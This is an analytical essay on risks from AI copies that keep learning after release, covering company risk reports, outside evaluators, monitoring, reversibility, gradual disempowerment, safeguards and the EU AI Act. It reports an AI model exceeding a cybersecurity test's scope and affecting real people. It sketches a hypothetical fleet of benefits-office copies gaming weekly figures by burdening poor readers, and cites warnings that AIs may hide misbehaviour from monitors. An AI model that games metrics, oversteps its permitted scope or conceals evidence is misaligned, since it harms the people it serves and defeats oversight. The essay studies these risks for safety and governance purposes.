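If the main reason for calling the risk low is that models have limited ability, that reason will weaken as they improve. It also applies more to a deliberate seizure of power than to the scattered errors in the benefits offices, because a model needs no special ability to make those errors.

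In the post on risk reports, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research criticises companies for neglecting misalignment that arises and spreads after release. He found no substantial analysis of the risk of losing control of AI in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1, xAI's on Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's on GPT-5.5, though OpenAI's contained more of the relevant evidence. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed that risk but didn't mention spread after release. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed the problem, and Mallen largely agreed with what it said, but its overall conclusions never referred to that discussion. They treated the model's motives at the start of its use as a guide to its motives throughout.

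Continual learning undermines that assumption. Mallen also anticipates the reply that earlier models never spread misalignment in use, so a slightly better one probably won't either. He thinks this would be reasonable if the earlier cases were representative, but each new model is more capable than those earlier ones.

Outsiders may soon see more, because Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. Anthropic says they would have access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the arrangement is voluntary and the companies keep a lot of control over what evaluators can examine and publish. Anthropic will pay the first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which is also its business partner. Evaluators would also see only what the developer can see. An evaluator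 at Anthropic could study how Claude's training might encourage bad behaviour, but could not see notes that a customer's agent kept on the customer's own server.

### Complaints, rivals and publicity

There is a good case that somebody would notice. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic then analysed the records and published its findings in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The system worked as it should, because an outside tester found the problem and told the public.

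Competitors have reasons to look for faults in one another's models too. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it chose to represent the most widely used OpenAI models. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the API rather than through Anthropic's finished products. Such tests can reveal a flaw in the model that every copy starts from, but not what one hospital's copy has learned since, because a rival has no access to that copy.

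Current models are also bad at hiding misbehavior. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the models' written reasoning and in computer logs. He links to an OpenAI case in which the company's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein expects AIs to start hiding the evidence, and advises companies to protect the systems that keep these records. For a fleet, poor concealment helps only if someone reads the records and knows what harm would look like. The benefits copies hid nothing, and in their notes they advised asking for more proof of income.

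Long public use without trouble is also evidence that a model is safe. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR worried that the model might recognise tests, and knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That reasoning is sound for harm that shows up quickly, but weeks of use provide little evidence about harm that only becomes visible a year later, for example when someone is evicted.

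Finally, users outnumber any team of auditors and can catch things that no test measures. They noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. How well this works depends on how the developer handles their complaints. Suppose 128 harmful copies each harm 20 people a month, and one victim in 100 complains. The developer would receive about 26 complaints from these victims. If the fleet of 100,000 copies normally produced one complaint per copy each month, the monthly total would vary by about 300 through chance alone, and nobody would notice an extra 26.

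The 26 complaints would stand out to someone who read what they were about, because 26 strangers would be describing the same odd request for a bank statement. A developer could easily and cheaply use a language model to sort 100,000 complaints by subject. But the developer would have to receive the complaints first, and a family that loses its rent support is more likely to write to the benefits office, if it writes to anyone, than to the company that made the assistant.

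## How dependent must society be, and could the harm be reversed?

A fault that goes unnoticed for a year does limited damage if people can then switch the copies off and get the work done some other way. The scenario therefore requires institutions that can't manage without the copies for as long as a repair takes. Companies already use AI heavily, but one large user says it could replace most of its models almost at once. Resetting a copy is usually easy, but it erases whatever useful things the copy has learned and doesn't undo the decisions the copy has already made.

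People often say that AI will be "integrated into society", which combines five assumptions: copies do a large share of some essential work, they act without anyone's approval, nothing else can replace them, people have lost the skill to do the work, and a failure in one place stops things elsewhere. A country could meet some of these conditions and be far from meeting the others.

### Use and dependence

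The food delivery company DoorDash told a congressional investigation that it had spent at least $5,000 running each of 25 families of Chinese AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Replacing one model that was built into a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could move most of its other uses to a different model almost immediately. It therefore uses these models widely without depending on them much.

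The more society depends on the copies, the more harm it suffers between switching them off and getting a replacement working. In the imaginary benefits offices, the copies handle 150,000 cases a month and the ministry has let two-thirds of its caseworkers go. If the full staff could once handle all the cases by hand, the remaining third can handle 50,000, so without the copies the queue grows by 100,000 a month. If hiring and training new caseworkers takes six months, 600,000 families are waiting by the end. A staff restored to its old size could only keep up with new applications, and with 10% more capacity it would need another 40 months to clear the queue.

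If a different assistant could take over after a week, the queue would reach only about 23,000. The copies do the same share of the work in both cases, so that share alone is a poor measure of how bad a shutdown would be.

### How much work do copies do, and who approves it?

Airbnb's assistant handles roughly 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another of its models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. In two days, the assistant deals with more people than the 300 benefits offices do in a month. At least in customer support, AI already handles the volume that the scenario needs, though mistakes there are usually easy to fix.

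It is much harder to say what share of a whole country's work AI does. In August 2026, 60% of the requests that Americans sent through OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, takes this as a sign that such models already matter economically. But the figure covers only AI use on one service, so it doesn't show how much of the country's work AI does. It also leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines, which leaves no billing record.

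The scenario requires copies to do most of the work only in a few areas where a long failure would be disastrous, such as paying pensions or distributing food, rather than across a whole country. Airbnb's figures aren't evidence about those areas.

DoorDash says it treats the actions its models propose as untrusted and relies on several overlapping safeguards, which is far more cautious than letting copies act alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that competition will weaken such caution, because a company that keeps close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. But DoorDash's precautions suggest that some companies still find the checks worthwhile.

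People can also keep formally approving decisions after they have stopped checking them properly. If a copy makes 200 decisions a day and a person spends two minutes on each, checking them takes six hours and 40 minutes, which uses up most of the labour the copy was supposed to save. A supervisor with ten copies has about 14 seconds per decision in an eight-hour day. In the benefits office scenario, caseworkers still sign off on every recommendation, and the catastrophe happens anyway. So this assumption may be closer to true than it appears from a company's written rules.

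### Could anything or anyone take over?

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) are much more pessimistic about replacement than DoorDash's answers would suggest. In the foreword to the report on their congressional investigation, they warn that removing a deeply embedded foreign technology takes years and costs billions. They compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

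The comparison with replacing network equipment seems too pessimistic for most uses of AI, because a company can often swap one model for another by changing its software rather than sending people to thousands of sites. DoorDash's worst case was six months.

The chairmen have a stronger point about price. Their committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones, and the best American one placed only tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Uren notes that American models can cost companies up to 30 times as much per token when run on someone else's servers. So substitutes exist, but some customers would have to pay much more or accept a worse model. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese models, which is not a commitment to do so.

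Continual learning would make copies harder to replace. A new model might be as capable as the old one, but it would have to learn which landlords in town answer letters and how the office's old database works. The longer a copy has learned on the job, the more its replacement would have to learn. If the office keeps rewarding the same weekly figures, the replacement may learn the same bad habit.

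Kulveit and colleagues worry that firms and workers will stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, which may be years before it does. The ministry in the example did this when it closed its training course. The resulting shortage of skilled people would then be another reason to use AI.

Medicine offers some evidence that people can lose skills when they rely on AI. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop. Even if the AI caused all of it, these doctors could still do their job, though less well, whereas the scenario requires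 something more like a generation of caseworkers who never learned theirs.

### When one failure stops other things

Of the five assumptions, the one about links between systems is the closest to being true already, mostly for reasons other than AI. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email and office software, payments at JPMorgan Chase, several Apple services and a classified network at the US National Security Agency. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest stop in 25 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that this was the worst run of outages since August 2013, by one researcher's count.

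The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected. But each one spread widely because many services depend on a few cloud, identity and payment platforms. The aviation failure began with a router installed during a switch from copper lines to fibre.

Microsoft's outage involved a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun rolling out over the summer. The defect caused the outage months later, when it combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The benefits offices that all stopped paying on 1 April failed in a similar way, when a new number format exposed a bad rule. Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its outage.

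Earlier failures spread in the same way and were expensive. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost the Fortune 500 an estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses in 2024. An Amazon outage in October 2025 affected thousands of customers after a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. An early estimate put the insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* adds that operations may stay disrupted after systems are restored.

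Still, engineers got these systems working again. Everyone could see that something had broken, the engineers knew what the system was supposed to do, and nobody gained from leaving it broken. People repairing a fleet that failed suddenly would have the same advantages, as long as they could still work out what had gone wrong. In the slow version of the benefits story, they would have none of these advantages.

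AI makes repairs more hurried. Microsoft's November security release fixed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier, and AI tools account for much of the general rise in discovered flaws. Companies must either install a fix before they have fully tested it, which may break something, or test it while attackers can still use the flaw. The government blamed the National Security Agency's outage on a patch. The owner of a faulty fleet would face much the same choice, because a hasty rollback could break other systems that rely on what the copies learned.

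Small outages give a limited test of how well people cope without a service they rely on. Important services traditionally aim to work 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Claude and GitHub are among the services that have been falling short of that goal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows Digital Reliability Cracking Under AI’s Weight* (2026). But an office that gets through an afternoon without its AI assistant may have done so by leaving the work until the next morning, which wouldn't help if the assistant were unavailable for months.

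### Gradual disempowerment

So far, the failures have been ones that a healthy society can repair. Two theories describe how society itself could lose that ability. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their own civilisation without any AI trying to take it, in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at the moment, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
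2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a rich company uses its money to shape the law.
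6. If enough of this happens together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they may be unable to secure even food and shelter.

The argument depends most on the idea that being needed protects people. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, clerks and soldiers can't mistreat too many of them, and even a totalitarian state needs guards, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which depend less on taxes and tend to listen less to their citizens.

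Oil is decent but inconclusive evidence for this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently outlast the need that helped create them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts and police, and an AI-run state might not need people for those jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to rescue the others moves the problem somewhere else. For instance, if the state taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would have less power over the state, and it would have more power over them. They add that life could be comfortable throughout, with growing wealth, less crime and better public services, so people might see no reason to object until they were no longer able to.

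Models that stop learning once deployed would be enough for all of this if they were cheaper and better than human workers. Kulveit and colleagues say that society could drift away from human interests even while each AI follows its instructions. Learning would mainly strengthen the fourth step, because copies that adapt to each workplace would discover more quickly what is really rewarded there.

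### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how harms that people don't usually consider existential, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, could together lead to an irreversible collapse. Many different AI systems cause these harms. Each harm affects only some parts of society, but the harms worsen one another, and each makes society a little less able to recover from the next. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes the collapse.

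In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't organise a response because nobody trusts them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that today's world is far more connected, so a local failure can become a global one, as Covid-19 did. The pandemic shows how quickly trouble can spread, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it is not a good example of a shock leading to permanent collapse.

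She also considers the complaint that the theory is too complicated to predict anything. She replies that the world is complicated, and that governments should monitor how harms build up. That seems like good advice, but she doesn't say how much accumulated harm would be too much. Without a threshold, it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against the theory.

Copies that learn have no special role in the 2040 story either. Much of the damage comes from people who misuse AI, including criminals and governments. A fleet that failed all at once could be the final shock, and one that made thousands of unnoticed bad decisions could add to the harm that builds up beforehand, but many other things could do the same.

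*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups the two theories as "gradual loss of control", but they differ in a way that matters for reversal. Kasirzadeh's theory involves a crash that everyone would notice, though too late. In Kulveit and colleagues' theory, there may never be a visible breakdown.

### Would people just let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that both theories treat people as onlookers. In both, each bad development makes the next one more likely, and hardly anything counteracts this. Real societies fight over technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Workers who lose their jobs to AI will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising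 than the textile workers were.

Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to disempower everyone, since the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and worker protections. This is a good point, especially about reversing the harm, because a country that had kept its caseworkers could help one that hadn't, or at least show it an alternative.

The criticism is a bit too harsh on both theories. Kasirzadeh's diagram of growing fragility includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and argue that AI could make protests easier for a government to predict and stop. They also expect competition to hurt countries that hold out. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, which is roughly what a defender of either theory would say.

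One reason to worry, even on Jedlička's own account, is that early choices can become very hard to undo because everyone has built around them, even when they weren't the best ones. Britain settled a fight over the width of its railway tracks with a law in 1846. Pushback therefore matters most while offices still have staff who remember the old way of working.

The theories describe a society in which the scenario's last premise holds, because the institutions that would normally repair the damage are too weak to do so or no longer answer to the people who were harmed. Neither theory is evidence that learning copies would go wrong, since frozen models could cause either kind of decline.

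### Resetting the copies

Deleting notes or restoring saved weights is quick, but removing a single bad lesson from the weights is not. A developer could restore the last version saved before the copy learned the lesson, then repeat all the later training without the harmful examples. To do this, the developer must know when the copy learned the lesson and still have the training data. A hospital may have had good reasons to delete that data, since much of it would be about patients.

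Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps working on every machine that has it. Often the developer doesn't know whom to warn. Over one year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading collection of open models, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for a model.

Customers may not know which model a product is built on. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the model. Before that, most Composer users would not have known that a safety warning about Kimi could apply to them.

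### What a reset throws away

A full reset also removes everything useful that a copy has learned. Resetting the learning agents in SEABENCH would have reduced the number of tasks they completed by about a quarter. Those agents had learned from only five tasks each, so a copy with two years of experience might lose far more.

The disruption from a reset also depends on whether anyone can tell which copies are harmful. In the earlier audit example, 128 of 100,000 copies are harmful by the eighth month. If the developer can identify them, it resets only those, and hardly anyone else notices. If it can't, it has to reset the whole fleet, and about 780 healthy copies lose what they have learned for every harmful one. The developer will then be tempted to wait for better information while the harm keeps doubling.

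Moving to a different model has a similar drawback. If Cursor gives up Chinese models, it can't simply transfer whatever Composer 2 has learned in its weights to a new base model. It would have to repeat the training on the new model, perhaps using the same records of users' work.

People may resist giving up an AI model for reasons that have nothing to do with work. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users were furious, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

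OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in about a day, a few months before that first attempt to retire the whole model. Retiring it took six months, although hardly anyone needed it for anything essential. So users' attachment to a model can delay a reversal without preventing it, at least when the attached users are few and the company is determined. An assistant that had learned about each of its users over several years would probably have more defenders, possibly including government ministers.

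### Decisions that stay made

The most serious limit on reversal has little to do with software. By the eighth month of the audit example, the harmful copies have worked for a total of

$$1+2+4+\dots+128=255 \text{ copy-months.}$$

At 200 a day, that is about 1.5 million decisions. Most of them may be fine, but someone has to check them to find out, which at ten minutes each would take about 160 people a full year. If auditors recognise only 1% of the harm and catch it in the 14th month, there are about 98 million decisions to check, which would take 10,000 people a year.

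The number of harmful copies doubles every month, so about half of their decisions come from the most recent month. Catching the problem one month earlier would halve the work, which would help more than any speedup of the reset.

A review also can't undo all the harm it finds. The ministry can pay a family the rent support they were owed, but someone else now lives in their old home. Nor can a review undo the harm to a patient who didn't get treatment in time.

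Britain has already suffered a harm of this kind from software that wasn't AI. In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software sometimes produced shortfalls that didn't exist. The people who ran the branches were contractually responsible for losses, so the Post Office demanded the money from them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

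Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having this problem. In England, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and people running village post offices had no access to the records that might have provided it. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. Ten years later, in a lawsuit brought by 555 people, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. In 2024, Parliament cleared hundreds of people with a single law. By then, some had been to prison, lost their homes or died. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

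The Post Office's Horizon software was a single central system that didn't learn, so it isn't evidence about whether copies would drift. Its victims complained loudly for years, unlike the families in the benefits story, who mostly gave up. The harm lasted because the Post Office defended the software against the people who reported its faults. The six premises don't include an operator defending its system in this way, which would make the scenario worse.

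The case does show that a trusted system can harm people for many years in a rich democracy with a free press and working courts. Courts, journalists and politicians eventually put right what they could, because the country's other institutions hadn't failed along with the Post Office. Replacing the software has taken even longer than clearing its victims. In 2025, branches were still using a version of Horizon, after the Post Office had struggled to build a replacement.

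## Which safeguards and rules fit a model that changes after release?

The most practical safeguards are to store what a copy learns as readable text, compare the copy regularly with the released model, and periodically replace it with a tested version. Each addresses a different premise of the scenario, but nearly all of them work only if someone has thought to measure the harm in question. Some laws already let AI systems learn after release if the developer described the changes in advance, which suits software that reads scans much better than an assistant that learns a whole job.

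### Readable notes, distance limits and logs

Storing what each copy learns as text weakens the premise that nobody checks the copies individually, because it makes checking quick. Each benefits copy adds a lesson or two to its notes every Friday, so the 300 copies write about 23,000 lessons a year. One person could check them all in about ten weeks, at a minute each. Sampling every office's decisions would have meant reading 60,000 cases a month.

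According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, storing what a copy learns as text also lets a filter check what the copy kept as well as what it saw. This helps against someone who teaches a copy something dangerous in pieces that each look harmless.

But a harmful lesson can look sensible, as "Ask for further proof of income early" does. The coding agent whose refusals fell by 45 points had stored only strategies from ordinary programming problems, so a reader would have had little reason to delete any of them.

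If experience pushes copies towards harm, a distance limit can stop them before they drift far. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article proposes that a deployed model stay within some measurable distance of its tested state, with an automatic retest if it drifts too far. The ministry could give every copy the same 500 old applications each month, with learning switched off. Suppose the released model asks for more documents in 60 of them. Chance alone would typically move that number by seven or so, so the ministry could order a full retest of any copy that asks in 85 or more. A copy that now asks in about 100 would trigger a retest roughly 96% of the time. If none of the 300 copies had changed, there would be about two false alarms a year.

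This test takes few resources and would have exposed the 60 bad copies within months. But it works only because the ministry knew to count requests for documents, and because the old applications include the kinds of people the copies had learned to put off.

A copy's distance from the original model is harder to measure in its weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) requires a model to stay inside a "safety basin", a region of possible weights in which the model remains safe, throughout its learning and not only at the end. Measuring the basin means changing the weights slightly in many directions and testing the model's safety each time, which takes a lot of computation during training. The paper instead filters the training examples by their gradients, which describe how each example would change the weights. Training on examples with moderate gradients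 left the basin about as wide as the original model's. Filtering may reduce drift, but it doesn't measure how far a particular copy has moved.

The Oxford Martin article suggests that researchers could monitor a model's internal workings. If they knew, for example, which 50 features made it refuse dangerous requests, a program could check those features after every update, perhaps detecting a change before it affected the copy's behaviour. Researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking such features as a model learns.

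Logs of what each copy learned also make individual checks easier, and they simplify repairs by showing which copies picked up a bad lesson and when. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends logging each new task, or change in the kind of data, as a separate event. After each event, the developer would test whether the model's earlier performance had fallen by more than a set tolerance. But a job rarely divides neatly into such events. The bank-statement trick began with one lucky month, which nobody would have logged as a new task. If a copy learns by updating its weights, the log can record only its training data, which may reveal little about what it learned from that data.

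### Keeping part of the model fixed

The Oxford Martin article also suggests separating the parts of a model that control its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. A copy could then learn from experience without changing whether it refuses dangerous requests.

Note-taking and LoRA already do this crudely, but neither protects safety reliably, because the fixed and changing parts produce each answer together.

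A fixed part of the system gives better protection if it can overrule the copy. For instance, the benefits software could keep every case open until a caseworker had phoned the applicant. That rule would have ended the trick whatever the copies had learned, but someone has to think of the rule, and the ministry has to pay for the phone calls.

### Renewing a copy's character

A developer could also counteract bad experience by repeating character training at regular intervals. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes the general approach as training that makes a sum of this kind as small as possible (an optional third term draws on records of past preferences):

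$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{earlier}}).$$

The first term measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ meets people's current wishes. The second measures how far its behaviour $\pi_\theta$ has moved from behaviour that people approved earlier, and $\lambda$ sets how much this second term counts. A large $\lambda$ preserves the copy's old character but slows changes people want, such as a new privacy rule. If $\lambda$ is small, the job's rewards influence the copy's behaviour more than the earlier approval does.

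*Context Awareness* reports some support for this idea in small models. In its experiment, models trained to have one of 11 characters were then trained on harmful data. In Qwen 2.5 7B, every character, including humorous and mathematical ones with no obvious connection to safety, reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers. Most also reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B, though the pattern differed between the two models.

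Those models had character training first and harmful training afterwards. A copy at work would alternate between the two, perhaps daily, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically studied such cycles. It cites research in which models tended to revert towards what they learned before their safety training, and larger models did so more strongly. It also cites findings that networks gradually lose their ability to learn if they keep training for long enough, so a copy might respond less and less to each new round of character training. Character training in general was "largely unexplored" in public research as of mid-2026, according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

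Renewal also has to compete with the job, whose rewards outweighed the safety examples in the booking experiment.

### Replacing copies with a tested snapshot

These scenarios assume that each copy keeps learning, which a developer can interrupt by periodically replacing the copies. If the developer replaces every copy monthly with a snapshot that has passed its tests, no copy carries more than a month of untested learning. Cursor's cycle shows that a company can test and replace a model every five hours, at least when all its customers share one model and the tests run automatically.

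It is hard to decide which lessons from the old copies to keep. If the snapshot contains none of them, every office loses its local knowledge each month. If it contains the ones that worked best, the tests have to detect any that are harmful. The bank-statement trick improved the weekly figures, so a developer who chose lessons by results would have spread it from 60 offices to all 300.

### Simulating a long career before release

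Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to learn before release how copies are likely to change. They argue that a test should follow a system's trajectory, meaning how its behavioural profile changes as it gains experience. Testing every copy after every update would do this, but it would be too expensive for a large fleet of general assistants.

One proposal starts with long simulated use. Many copies work in parallel over many sessions and learn just as they would with a customer. Evaluators can write the tasks themselves, which lets them test deliberate attacks. They can also have models play users who react to what the copy does, or let the copy choose its own next step. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the copy's own reflection. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off and test the copy's abilities and tendencies. They can then estimate how often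 ordinary use leads to bad results, and how much effort an attacker would need to cause them.

The results also provide training data for a program that forecasts how live copies will change. The program predicts a copy's behavioural profile some number of steps ahead from its current state and likely inputs. It should give a confidence level with each prediction, and raise a warning when a copy becomes hard to predict or when someone seems to be steering it. If it predicted a 30% chance that the hospital's copy would stop asking about the release form within three months, the hospital could intervene before that happened.

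The simulation would test whether experience pushes copies towards harm, and the forecasts would show which copies most need an individual check. The proposal includes no new experiment. The earlier customer-service experiment, in which researchers tested an agent after every ten rounds, resembles it on a small scale. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within one conversation.

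Forecasts could fail because small differences grow, as they do in the weather. Suppose that the gap between the forecast and the real copy starts at $\delta_0$ and doubles every month. It reaches a size $\Delta$, at which the forecast is useless, after

$$T=\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\ \text{months}.$$

If evaluators can measure a copy's state to within 1% and tolerate an error of 30%, they can forecast about 4.9 months ahead. Measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 3.3 months. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a single pair of copies that start almost alike and end far apart proves that this problem exists. To rule it out, someone would have to show that it occurs nowhere, including in situations that were never simulated.

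Copies may also settle into end states that the simulation never reaches. A copy that starts with a few notes favouring haste might look them up, act hastily and write more like them, while a copy that starts out cautious would never reach that state. Users can make such a state harder to leave by rewarding the behaviour that comes with it.

Suppose that one career in 1,000 ends badly in this way. Evaluators who simulated 200 careers would have an 82% chance of seeing no bad endings, yet about 100 copies in a fleet of 100,000 would end badly. The evaluators would need to simulate about 3,000 careers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad ending. If each career lasts 18 months, the benefits copies would have to work through 27 million simulated cases, as many as the country produces in 15 years.

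Cheap models could make such a simulation affordable. But the simulated applicants would also have to behave like real ones. If none of them failed to answer a letter because they had trouble reading it, no simulated copy would discover the trick.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think that developers can design around both obstacles. Developers could choose update rules that shrink differences between copies. If two copies receive the same inputs, and each update shrinks the gap between them by at least 1%, less than 1% of the original gap remains after 500 updates. Such a copy would be easier to forecast, but it would have forgotten almost everything it learned more than 500 updates ago. Developers could also stop a copy from learning beyond the period that forecasts cover, or pause and reverse its learning when the forecasts no longer match its behavior.

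Curious copies would explore more end states during the simulation but be harder to predict. Rewarding copies for avoiding surprises would have the opposite effects. Developers could choose whether to adopt any of these designs, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that some won't unless rules require it.

### How learning could make copies safer

Continual learning also has advantages for safety. A frozen model keeps its faults until the next version, and until then the developer can usually only add instructions, as OpenAI did to stop Codex from mentioning goblins. A developer could quickly retrain a copy that handles a new situation badly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that this might fix the fault more robustly than instructions would, but cautions that methods that teach skills well may not teach values as well. Jackson and colleagues similarly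 treat each attempt at reward hacking as a bug report that helps them improve the training. Fast correction would also weaken the premise that reversal would lose too much, because a ministry could teach its copies to drop one habit without erasing everything else they know.

Monitors now mostly see what a model does and the reasoning it writes down for the task at hand. Readable memories would also show them what a copy believes about its users and its work. One reader of the essay commented that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it says, because that choice is harder to fake. That seems plausible as long as nobody rewards copies for writing reassuring notes.

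Copies that remember more could also explain their actions better. When researchers ask a current model why it did something odd, the software has often already removed the reasoning that led to the action. A benefits copy with a detailed memory could tell an inspector what happened in October and why it began to ask for bank statements. The explanation would be useful only if the copy were honest, but the benefits copies had no reason to lie.

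### What EU law says about systems that learn

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for systems that keep learning. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits. The benefits assistant would therefore count as high-risk, while the law firm's assistant mostly would not. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that makes it, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

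Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the system learns don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents, according to Article 43(4) in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which shows the wording from before this year's amendment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed those changes.

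Whether the exemption applies therefore depends largely on what the provider writes down at the start. If the provider writes only that each copy will learn from its office's figures which papers to request, it could argue that the bank-statement trick was a planned change. If it also writes that no group of applicants may face more than a slight rise in requests, the trick breaks that limit and the exemption no longer covers it. For benefits systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve a vague plan beforehand.

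Two other articles fit the scenario better. Article 15(4) requires developers of learning systems to prevent or reduce feedback loops in which biased outputs shape later inputs. The benefits copies created such a loop when they asked people who read poorly for more documents and then learned from the closed cases. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This makes the scenario's assumption that nobody checks less likely to hold, but much of the data would come from the customer, and the ministry's figures were all improving.

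The law also treats each system separately. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic and to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first company retrains its system under a plan it declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the same risk score now means something different, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Copies that learn would create many more such changes, and most would be too small for anyone to announce. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on how to distinguish a routine update from a substantial modification.

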